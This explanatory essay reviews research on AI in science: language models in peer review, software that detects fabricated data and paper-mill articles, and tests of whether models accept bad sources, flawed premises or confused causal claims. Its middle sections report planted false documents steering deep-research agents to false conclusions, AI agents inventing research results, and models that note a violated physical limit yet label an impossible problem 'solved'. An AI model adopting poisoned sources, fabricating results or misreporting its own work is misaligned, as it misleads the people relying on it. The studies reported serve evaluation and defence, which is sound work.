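The preprint *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, where authors could insist on reviewers who would not use language models. Authors did not insist on this for 16,877 papers. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to a policy that banned all use of language models. They left the other 15,191 under a policy that let reviewers use models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

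Effect sizes in the table are Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), except for acceptance, which uses Cramér's V. Both are close to zero when the groups barely differ.

| Outcome | Use banned | Limited use allowed | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | 0.01 |
| Mean paper score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.02 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.04 |
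| Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 | 0.26 |
| Review quality, rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of individual papers, gave slightly higher ratings to reviews written under the permissive policy. About half of this advantage disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for the length of the reviews. They also randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one policy or the other and compared reviews of the same paper. Reviewers under the permissive policy again wrote slightly more, but the quality ratings did not differ.

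The experiment tested a ban on language models, which many reviewers broke. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. The gap was much smaller when Pangram's software classified the reviews. Among randomly assigned reviewers, it labeled 48% of reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% of those written under the permissive policy. The software can miss a reviewer who used a model only to understand the paper, and detectors often mistake polished human text for AI text.

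The interpretation of the near-zero effect on scores depends on how many reviewers changed their behaviour because of the rule. Suppose the rule affected scores only by changing who used a model. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference in score between the randomly assigned groups is about 0.07 points either way. If the rule changed the behaviour of 69% of reviewers, as the survey suggests, their average score is unlikely to have moved by more than a tenth of a point. If it changed the behaviour of only 13%, as Pangram's figures suggest, their average score could have moved by half a point. Because the permissive policy still prohibited AI judgments, the experiment provides little evidence about reviews that a model writes from start to finish.

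An earlier randomised study at ICLR 2025 used AI to improve human reviews. Nitya Thakkar, James Zou and colleagues published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, but the reviews date from late 2024, so the models are old. Their system, the Review Feedback Agent, combined five language models to check reviews and suggest improvements. The study covered more than 20,000 reviews, according to Kim and colleagues. PCtipp's *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser* reports that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, adopting over 12,000 suggestions. The revised reviews were typically 80 words longer than those of the control group, and experts who did not know which reviews had received AI feedback rated the assisted ones as clearer and more informative. Since reviewers chose whether to revise, some of the extra length may reflect more conscientious reviewers.

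AI reports can also influence which problems human reviewers look for. In the working paper *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, the economist Gans (2026) points out that this can happen even when the report arrives after the human reviews, if reviewers know in advance what it will check. They might leave the statistics to the software. Gans suggests that journals randomly vary who receives the AI assessment and compare how much reviewers disagree. This would not require knowing the true quality of any manuscript, but greater agreement would not show that the reviewers were right.

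### Feedback for authors before submission

In an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Zou describes AI as a critic that authors can consult at any time before they submit a paper. Google's Paper Assistant Tool serves this purpose. It divides a manuscript into segments, uses more computing power on the difficult ones and has separate agents check each segment with access to the full paper. Another agent merges their reports and searches the web to catch invented papers or theorems. A version built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found 90% of 29 real errors from the SPOT benchmark, all in mathematics or computer science, compared with 55% for a single call to the same model.

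In November 2025, Google offered an earlier version of the tool, built on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, to authors submitting to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. It offered the same version to authors submitting to ICML in January 2026. Only the authors saw the feedback. Jayaram and colleagues, who developed the tool, report that 97% of the 124 STOC respondents and 92% of the 733 ICML respondents said they would use it again.

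The preprint reports that 91% of respondents to the ICML survey found the feedback very or mostly helpful. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, an earlier blog post by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives 73%, based on 869 responses. The post also specifies that the 35% who reported serious gaps in their theory are a share of respondents whose papers contained theory, and that the 31% who ran new experiments are a share of those whose papers had experimental results. The tool had reviewed about 4,500 papers, so even the larger survey had fewer than one response for every five papers, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer.

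### Preference and correctness

In the same surveys, only 65% of respondents at ICML and 56% at STOC rated the tool's feedback as mostly or entirely factual, so many authors must have found it helpful without considering it mostly accurate. This is reasonable, because authors can quickly dismiss a false criticism of their own paper, while a single correct one may save them from publishing a mistake. An editor with the same report cannot dismiss the false criticisms as easily and may reject a sound paper because of them.

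High ratings are good evidence that readers find a review clear and useful. When authors report that they repaired a proof or ran a new experiment, that is some evidence that a criticism was right. But ratings also depend on other qualities. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. Language models can easily write long reviews, so this bias can raise their ratings even when the extra text is worthless.

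Experts have to check a review's individual criticisms against the paper to find out whether the review is correct. Scalene (2026), a newsletter about peer review, describes a May 2026 preprint in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The newsletter concludes from this and similar comparisons that AI is getting closer to replacing human reviewers but is "not that close yet".

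An expert who checks every criticism in a review may still rate it highly without noticing that it misses a fatal flaw in the paper.

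## Can software detect fabricated data, manipulated images and paper-mill articles?

Software can catch careless fabrication, such as impossible averages, copied images and abstracts that resemble those of known fake papers. It does much worse with invented data that are internally consistent and with images altered using AI. Even good detectors raise enough false alarms that a flag alone doesn't prove fraud.

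An honest mistake often leaves a contradiction, such as a total that doesn't match the numbers in its table. But someone who invents a whole dataset can calculate every statistic from it correctly, leaving no contradictions in the paper. An editor cannot tell from the paper alone whether the experiment took place, so a detector has to look for features that real measurements rarely produce. Most of these features can also have innocent causes.

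Intent can be unclear even after a retraction. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that attributed 43% of retractions to fraud and 21% to honest error. For the preprint *Retractions Revisited* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 sorted 16,663 retraction notices into fraud, not fraud and unclear. The two models agreed on 98% of the notices, but only 9% ended up in the fraud category. Sorting notices is far easier than judging papers, because a notice often states what investigators found.

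### Numbers that cannot be right

The free program statcheck looks for misreported p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Psychologists report the p-value with a test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which depend mainly on the sample size. Statcheck extracts these numbers from a paper, uses them to recalculate the p-value, and compares the result with the printed one (Nuijten and Polanin, 2020).

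For example, a t statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.036. If the paper lists 0.02, statcheck flags an inconsistency. If it lists 0.06, statcheck flags a gross inconsistency, because the correct value is significant and the listed one is not.

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on over 250,000 p-values published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. EASE's *Statistical reporting errors in psychology* (2016) reports that half of the papers contained at least one inconsistency and one in eight contained a gross one. Inconsistencies this common must mostly be accidental, so they are poor evidence of fraud.

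Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, puts the program's overall accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%. Some of its mistakes are predictable. For example, it can wrongly flag certain one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction (*What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*). The program can also detect that numbers disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a reported average is mathematically possible. Suppose 25 people answer a question with whole numbers and a paper reports a mean of 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number, but 86/25 is 3.44 and 87/25 is 3.48, so no set of 25 answers can have a mean of 3.47.

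With 25 people, only 25 of every 100 two-decimal means are possible. A mean made up at random would pass the test about a quarter of the time, and three made-up means would all pass less than 2% of the time. The test loses power as samples grow, and with 100 people or more, every two-decimal mean is possible.

A failed GRIM test may also have an innocent explanation. If six of the 25 people skipped the question, a mean of 3.47 is possible, because 66/19 rounds to 3.47. The only error would then be the paper's failure to report the missing answers.

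Neither program can detect fabrication by someone who invents the 25 individual answers and calculates the mean and p-value from them with a computer. Mo and colleagues consider this a major gap in medical research, where an invented set of patient records can be statistically plausible.

### Tests on fabricated results

More elaborate methods look for patterns across a whole dataset. The 2021 study *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* used digit frequencies to separate measurements of 100 real tumour samples from 50 invented ones with near-perfect accuracy. The researchers made the fakes themselves, using three methods. A detector that learns from such examples may fail when a fabricator uses a different method.

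In the preprint *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) trained a detector on papers about language technology that GPT-4o had written, with tables of results from experiments that never took place. The detector uses a small language model, GPT-2, to measure separately how predictable a table's headings and digits are. Fabricated tables tend to have conventional headings but digits that are unusual by comparison. They are also often too tidy, with more repeated values and more sorted columns than real tables.

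A common measure of such detectors is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random fake gets a more suspicious score than a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector's AUC was 0.987 on new GPT-4o papers and 0.883 on papers by GPT-5.2, whose papers were not in its training data.

With the false-alarm rate held to about 5%, the detector's recall fell from 93% to 22%, although its AUC was still fairly high at 0.883. If one paper in ten were fabricated, precision would fall from 66% to 31%. Huang and colleagues recommend using the detector only to choose which papers people should examine, not as evidence of misconduct.

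*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, tested whether AI agents would notice fabrication without a specialised detector. The agents had to review a manuscript and its dataset, in which every reported result ended in the same digit. If final digits were random, the chance of this with just 20 results would be one in 10¹⁹. Of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold tested, only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code caught the fabrication. The same model missed it in two other scaffolds. Most agents reported minor problems with reproducibility instead.

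Any of these agents could have written the few lines of code needed to count final digits, so the hard part was thinking to check. But this was a single dataset, so Claude Code may have succeeded by luck, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 may do better.

Software can also check records of how the work was done. *ResearchGym* (2026) used GPT-5 to inspect 46 research runs by AI agents for cheating, including inventing results. Human reviewers confirmed every case it flagged but found many others that it had missed.

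### The writing style of paper mills

A paper mill is a business that produces and sells scientific manuscripts, often with invented data. Mills work quickly and reuse templates, which can leave traces in the text. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that James Heathers, one of the inventors of the GRIM test, found the same few odd errors in about 200 papers. Several mentioned "5 mL gel-containing biochemistry tubes", and some misspelled the mathematician Kolmogorov's name in the same way. Heathers suspects that a mill sold variants of one paper.

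*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) looked for subtler similarities using BERT, a small language model well suited to sorting text into categories. The researchers trained and tested it on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database lists as retracted paper-mill products, and an equal number of papers they presumed genuine. The presumed genuine papers came from four prestigious journals or from countries with few or no known paper-mill retractions, such as Sweden and Taiwan.

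The classifier had 87% recall and 96% specificity on papers held back from training. It had the same recall and 99% specificity on a separate set of 6,194 papers, half of them suspected mill products that image-integrity experts had collected. Scancar and colleagues then ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024, and it flagged 261,245 (9.87%). The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% in the early 2020s.

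The classifier also flagged 72% of 873 papers already under suspicion because earlier studies had found problems with their genetic sequences or cell lines, although it had no information about those problems. This is encouraging, but the classifier generally flags laboratory research more often than other cancer research. A fairer test would compare these papers with others from the same specialties and years that don't have such problems.

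The share of the 261,245 flags that are wrong depends on how common paper-mill articles really are. The table calculates precision from the classifier's published recall and its two specificities.

| True share of paper-mill articles | False flags at 96% specificity | False flags at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% of flags | 53% of flags |
| 3% | 60% | 27% |
| 10% | 29% | 9% |

An earlier estimate put the share at 3% for biology and medicine as a whole. Scancar and colleagues think it is probably higher in cancer research. They estimate that about 30% of the flags would be false if the true share were 10%.

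Judging by the number of flags, the error rate could be even higher than the table shows. If 3% of the cancer papers came from mills, that would be about 79,000 papers, and a classifier with 87% recall would catch about 69,000 of them. The other 192,000 flags, or 74%, would be false. The classifier's specificity on the cancer literature would then be about 92.5%, lower than in either test. This is plausible because ordinary genuine papers probably resemble mill products more than papers in *Cell* do. If the true share were 10%, about 31,000 flags, or 12%, would be false.

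The classifier may also have learned to recognise how Chinese researchers write in English. It flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of those from the United States. Scancar and colleagues take some reassurance from finding that Chinese papers account for 90% of the mill papers it missed, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests. But mill papers made up half of the test papers and few of the genuine ones were Chinese, so about 90% of all the mill papers must have been Chinese. The figure is therefore little evidence against bias. A better test would measure specificity on ordinary Chinese papers that experts have confirmed are genuine.

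### Copied images

Fabricators sometimes reuse a picture from one experiment as the result of another. Duplication detectors such as ImageTwin and Proofig compare figures across large numbers of papers. Such software typically splits each figure into panels, converts each panel into numbers that describe its visual features, and searches a database for close matches. These numbers need to stay nearly the same when somebody flips, rotates or brightens the picture. A person can then compare the matching areas side by side.

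Mo and colleagues report that Elisabeth Bik's team examined over 20,000 biomedical papers by eye and found inappropriately duplicated images in about 4%. At least half of these cases suggested deliberate manipulation. Others may have been accidents, such as inserting the wrong file, so a match shows that two images share a source but not whether the duplication was deliberate.

General-purpose models have been poor substitutes for specialised software. *THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 models could identify how one image panel had been altered to produce another. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 38% when the copy had one alteration and 17% when it had three. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so newer models may do better.

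Duplication software needs an earlier copy to match. If AI generates a new image, there may be no such copy.

### Images altered by AI

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested whether people and software could recognise images that generative AI had altered to change an experiment's apparent result. They used 52 authentic images from 16 published studies and 52 altered versions. Some were western blots, in which a darker band indicates more of a protein. The others showed tumours grown from cells transplanted under the skin of laboratory animals.

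The 24 human judges were active peer reviewers with doctorates and more than five years of research experience, but no forensic training. Their mean accuracy was 50.5%, about the level of chance. They judged 38.5% of the altered images and 38.5% of the authentic ones to be altered.

The three commercial detectors had mixed results:

| Detector | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 0.790 | 0.695 to 0.885 |
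| Is It AI | 0.733 | 0.645 to 0.821 |
| Illuminarty | 0.485 | 0.372 to 0.598 |

These detectors were designed mainly for general images, so the results do not show how well a detector trained on western blots would perform. The test was also harder than a random sample of forgeries, because Luo and colleagues discarded unsuccessful attempts. It covered only two kinds of image, so the results may not apply to others, although *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* cites a similar finding for microscopy, from a survey in which 250 scientists told real images from AI-generated ones with 40% to 51% accuracy.

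### What an editor can do with a flag

A software flag is a reason to ask the authors questions. If statcheck finds an inconsistency, the editor can ask them to correct or explain it, as the psychology publisher PsychOpen does before publication. If software flags an image, the editor can request the original, uncropped file. Luo and colleagues recommend requiring everyone to provide such files at submission, checking the files' metadata, and asking reviewers to look for results that make no biological sense.

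Original data can reveal problems that don't show in the paper. Mo and colleagues report that editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patients' data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44% of them. Fabricators can invent individual records too, but keeping hundreds of them consistent with one another is harder than inventing a summary table.

Checks are most useful in combination. If 3% of submissions come from paper mills, a flag from a classifier with 87% recall and 96% specificity has a 40% chance of being right. If a second, equally good check also flags the paper, the chance rises to about 94%, as long as the two checks make their mistakes independently. Two text classifiers trained on the same retractions would not make independent mistakes, but a text classifier and an examination of the original images might. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication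 Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes a similar approach, in which investigators assessed clinical trials in seven areas, including patient numbers and timing, and contacted editors if several areas raised concerns or a single finding strongly suggested a problem with the data.

Three journals are trying out the paper-mill classifier on cancer manuscripts. People make the final decisions, and the journals never reject a paper because of the classifier alone. The journals don't tell authors when the classifier flags their paper, in case paper mills use the information to change their templates. This makes human checking more important, because authors can't dispute a mistaken flag they don't know about.

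Publicising unchecked flags can also cause resentment. R-bloggers' *Statcheck* reports that after statcheck's developers posted automated results for 50,000 papers on the discussion site PubPeer, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science called it "methodological terrorism". Authors can check and correct an inconsistent p-value, but a researcher flagged because an abstract resembles those of fraudulent papers has no specific allegation to rebut. Some researchers are also more likely than others to be falsely flagged. Rock-Torcivia describes a study in which AI-text detectors misclassified more than half of the samples by non-native English writers.

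A journal that treated the classifier's flags as proof could reject more honest papers than fake ones.

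## Do language models distrust a bad source or a flawed premise?

Language models often don't distrust a bad source or a flawed premise unless someone asks them to check. The reviewers and detectors described so far had instructions to look for faults. In everyday use, the task is something else, such as writing a summary or calculating a number, and the false claim is usually in a page the model found in a search or in an assumption behind the user's question. Models then often repeat claims they would reject if asked directly. The newest models have largely stopped doing this on one test of flawed premises. Results for bad sources are worse, although few of those results come from the strongest current models.

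### Retracted articles

A retracted article is a simple example of a bad source, because the journal has already announced that something is wrong with it. In the April 2026 preprint *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall gave three open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether the journal had withdrawn each one. The models had no web access. Thelwall chose articles that had attracted a lot of public attention and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

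GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. When a model answered that an article had not been retracted, it often explained that the abstract didn't mention a retraction. Even the correct answers usually came with wrong details. For example, Gemma 3 gave data fabrication as the reason a paper on superconductivity was withdrawn, but the passages Thelwall quotes from the journal's notice don't mention fabrication.

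The models rarely reported a retraction that hadn't happened. Thelwall also gave them the titles and abstracts of 34,070 ordinary articles from the publisher MDPI, and they wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of nearly 49,000 usable answers. But retractions are rare too. Suppose about 20 of 10,000 papers have been retracted. A model that recognised 15% of them would correctly flag three, and at the same rate of false reports it would also flag about six papers that had not been retracted. Only a third of its retraction claims would be right, and probably fewer, because most retractions get much less publicity than these 161.

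Thelwall then gave the models full articles from eight MDPI journals, asked whether the research methods contained clear errors, and told them to leave out anything doubtful. Gemma 3 reported clear errors in at least 97% of the articles from every journal, and GPT OSS in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. Thelwall looked at 30 of the articles and found a plausible problem in only two. Other complaints were wrong or concerned small slips, such as a missing decimal point, which are common in published papers. The same models therefore trusted most retracted articles under one question and doubted most ordinary articles under another, so neither answer would help a reader identify the unsound ones.

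### False documents among the search results

Web access should help, since an agent can look up a claim before repeating it. Deep-research agents run many searches, read what they find and write long reports with citations. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) tested whether these agents would accept false documents hidden among their search results.

For each of 100 research questions, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write documents that supported one false conclusion. The documents were attributed to institutions of high, medium or low authority and looked like scientific papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. The researchers inserted the 5,933 documents that passed screening only into the agents' search results, so none appeared on the public web.

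The *false-conclusion adoption rate* is the percentage of completed reports that endorse the false conclusion. A report that only mentions or refutes the conclusion doesn't count. The table gives the rate for two open-source scaffolds, each running on three models, when the search results included three false papers from apparently prestigious institutions.

| Scaffold | Intern-S1-Pro | Qwen3.5-397B | DeepSeek-V4 Pro |
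|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| WebThinker | 55% | 50% | 60% |

Each figure comes from about 100 reports, so a gap of five points means little. With no false documents, the rate was zero in all six combinations, and a single false document raised the average to 54.7%. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 54% of its reports. It received the documents through an interface for the user's own files, which may have made them look more trustworthy than ordinary search results.

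All three models in the table had already recognised these documents as false. During screening, five models with web access checked every document, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those that all five judged misleading. The models could therefore identify the false claims when that was their only task, but they often failed to while researching a larger question.

The average rate was 40.5% when the documents were present from the start and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that sees a false claim early may later find better evidence and drop the claim.

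### Bixonimania, a disease that did not exist

In spring 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a doctoral researcher at the University of Gothenburg, posted two preprints about an eyelid condition called bixonimania. She had made up the disease, the lead author (Lazljiv Izgubljenovic) and his university to see how quickly false information would spread through AI systems, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*.

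The preprints were easy to recognise as fakes. Dagens' *Scientists invented fake disease* reports that they mentioned Starfleet Academy and "fifty made-up individuals", and contained the words "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, chatbots were presenting the condition as real. Microsoft Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini linked it to blue light and suggested seeing a doctor. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* describes a paper in the journal *Cureus* that cited the disease as genuine and was later retracted.

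The chatbots probably found the preprints by searching the web, because developers usually take months to train a new model. A search for the name would have returned little except the fakes, so no other source raised doubts, but the preprints themselves contained warnings.

These answers came from outdated models, and OpenAI and Google have said their newer systems do better. In spring 2026, ChatGPT described bixonimania as probably made up or a fringe idea, while Perplexity still called it an emerging disease. ChatGPT's answer is weak evidence of improved judgment, because by then the web also contained evidence of the hoax.

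### Citations that do not support the sentence

A report can cite a genuine source and still misstate what it contains. In *Cited but Not Verified*, a May 2026 preprint from the consultancy PwC, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues audited the citations in research reports by 14 models. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. A model judged the last two, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments.

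For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. The pages supported the sentences that cited them less often, in 77% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% for GPT-5.4 and 39% for GPT-5 Mini. The open-weight OSS-120B was lowest, at 24%.

These figures may be too pessimistic. The audit applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant to attribute to that page. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. And a sentence can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it.

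More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still led to relevant pages, so a reader who skimmed a few would probably not have noticed the decline.

### Problems with no valid solution

Tests with a flawed premise can be more precise than tests with a bad source, because a problem can be mathematically proven to have no answer. In an October 2026 preprint, *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some problems described a load that would make the beam collapse or a speed that would burst the disk.

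One problem concerns a beam on three supports, which collapses when all its loads are multiplied by about 1.701. The problem sets this multiplier, called the load factor, at 2.211, about 30% beyond collapse, and asks for four quantities. Three don't depend on the stated factor. The fourth is the bending moment that remains at the middle support after the beam is loaded to 2.211 and unloaded. This has no valid value because the beam cannot carry that load, so a model should label the problem "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse factor, but still gave a value for the fourth quantity and labelled the problem "solved".

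The table shows results for eight of the models. The prompt did not warn them that some problems were impossible.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Valid problems solved (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 18 | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 38 |
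| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 10 | 6 |

The top three models made no mistakes on the impossible problems. GPT-6 Luna rejected most of them, but it also rejected 18 of the 38 valid problems.

Claude Opus 5 answered 28 of the 38 impossible problems, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 33 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 13. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, because when Yang and Wang asked only for the collapse load or burst speed, these models got at least nine of ten answers close enough to tell whether the problem was possible. In 27 of the 74 answers to impossible problems, the model stated or printed the violation and still reported "solved". Another 29 fitted a different problem that had a solution, such as a beam with a stronger section at the middle support. The remaining 18 showed no sign that the model had checked the limit.

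Some of these answers may be defensible. If the printed numbers are rounded, a load slightly above the limit might really be below it, and the text didn't state one assumption about the middle support. But six of the beams were impossible under either assumption about the support and at every rounding tested, and Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of those six.

Clearer wording helped, but not reliably. In a later run on the same 20 impossible beam problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected 3 under the original instructions. It rejected 10 when the instructions told it to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value, and 14 when it could label each quantity separately. But on 40 new impossible problems, it rejected 20 with separate labels and 19 without them. In another run on the original beam problems, stating the missing assumption about the support and that the data were exact raised rejections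 from 0 to 5 of 20.

Asking only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed worked much better. With that question, Claude Opus 5 rejected all 40 new impossible problems and none of the 40 valid ones. In full answers, it had accepted about half of the same impossible problems.

### Wrong values in a standard reference

By contrast, when chemist Sebastian Pios's model gave different boiling points from a reference database, the database was wrong and the model helped expose the errors. Inc. Russia notes that chemists use these values to identify substances and plan distillations, so the errors could have caused real trouble. Qazinform reports that the model also exposed a typo in an older paper and inaccurate measurements that modern reference works had copied from century-old studies.

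This kind of error detection doesn't require a language model. Qu, Kearsley and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict boiling points from a two-dimensional sketch of each molecule. Its predictions were typically within 6 kelvins, and during training it identified errors in the input data. A listed value 50 kelvins from the prediction is worth checking, but a difference of 5 kelvins could easily be the network's own error.

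A chemist can compare the reference with a prediction of this kind, but a research agent that reads a misleading report often has no independent estimate to check it against.

### Why models accept bad sources and premises

One explanation is that nobody asks the model to check. Researchers have tested this explanation more directly than the others, and it accounts for much of the failure. The feasibility question eliminated Claude Opus 5's mistakes on the new beams and disks. For the research agents, Zhu and colleagues told them to treat retrieved information as unverified until other evidence confirmed it, which lowered DeerFlow's adoption rates from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. When a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim, the rates were 20–58%. That agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the false documents again and accept them.

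The wording of the request probably also affects how often a model raises false alarms. "Can the beam carry this load?" has one correct answer, while "Does this article contain clear errors?" encourages a model to report errors. But Thelwall tested older and weaker models than Yang and Wang did, which may explain much of the difference.

Another possibility is that models lack a reliable record of a source's standing. Thelwall's results support this for retractions, at least when a model cannot search the web. The research agents did respond to apparent standing. Gemini Deep Research adopted 54% of the false conclusions from high-authority sources but only 8% of those from low-authority ones. The agents also adopted more false conclusions from documents that looked like papers (61% on average for the open-source agents) than from social media posts (37.5%). A false document can imitate both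 signals. A useful next test would attach accurate information about each source, such as a retraction notice, and check whether the agent stops relying on it.

A third explanation is that training rewards models for being helpful, and an answer usually seems more helpful than a refusal. Yang and Wang tested a related idea by telling models they would gain one point for a correct answer, lose nine for a wrong one and score zero for "cannot solve". Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%. Under this rule, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks and no valid ones, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 valid beams.

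The result fits the helpfulness explanation, but the rule also reminds the model that it may decline, and that reminder alone could explain it. Yang and Wang also tested whether Claude Opus 5 accepts impossible problems to avoid discarding the valid parts of its answer. If so, it should have rejected fewer problems when they asked for more valid quantities, but rejections rose from 14 to 18 of 20. None of these studies isolated the effect of training, which would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards for declining.

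## Can language models tell causes from correlations and design an experiment that separates them?

Leading language models can usually explain why a correlation doesn't prove a cause when asked to consider that question, but they mostly leave out the warning when asked for advice. Most of them are worse at designing experiments than at interpreting them. In a November 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra identified the right causes in all 15 simulated systems, but most other models rarely or never ran the comparisons needed to find them.

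### How a confounder can reverse a result

A well-known comparison of two kidney-stone treatments shows why correlations mislead. The table gives the number of patients whose treatment succeeded.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

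Treatment A did better than treatment B for both small and large stones, yet it did worse overall. This happened because large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of the patients who received A had them, compared with 23% of those who received B. Stone size is a confounder because it influenced both the choice of treatment and the chance of success.

One remedy is to estimate how each treatment would have done with the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones. With that mix, A would have succeeded in about 83% of cases and B in about 78%, almost exactly the reverse of the raw totals. But this calculation is possible only because someone recorded stone size. If the two groups also differed in age or general health and nobody recorded it, no calculation could correct for it.

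Randomization deals with both kinds of confounder. If a coin toss decides which treatment each patient gets, the two groups will have roughly equal numbers of patients with large stones, and will be roughly alike in every other characteristic, measured or not. Some imbalance will remain by chance, but it shrinks as the groups grow, and standard statistical tests allow for it.

### Tests of causal reading

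The early results were poor. Corr2Cause, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023, describes correlations among several variables and asks whether a causal claim follows from them. The models of the time performed close to random, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*

In a preprint from October 2025, Carro and colleagues test models with a task borrowed from psychology. A model reads a list of 20 to 100 patients that states whether each one took a medicine and whether each recovered. It then rates how effective the medicine is, from 0 to 100. In all 1,000 lists, the recovery rate is the same with and without the medicine, so the right rating is 0.

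| Model | Mean rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 20.5% |

All three models date from 2024, so these results describe older models. They may also exaggerate the problem. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a rating scale, and the study had no human comparison group. Some lists concerned real remedies, such as paracetamol for fever, where background knowledge justifies a high rating whatever the list shows. But background knowledge can't fully explain the results, because the models rated invented medicines at least as highly.

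*CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) used about 3,000 school examination questions to test whether models can tell if one statement explains another or is only related to it. For example, the cerebellum coordinates movement and the medulla regulates coughing, but the second fact doesn't explain the first. When both statements were true, the best of the 21 open-weight models tested scored 0.55 on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1.

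Smaller models tended to reject explanations and larger ones to accept them. Llama 3.2 1B accepted only 12% of the true explanations and rejected 87% of the false ones, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted 85% and rejected 64%. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar have only weak evidence for their conclusion that models mistake similar wording for a causal link. The false explanations that one model, Phi-4, accepted were closer in wording to the fact they supposedly explained than the ones it rejected, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. True explanations were also closer in wording to the fact than false ones, so similarity is a legitimate but poor clue.

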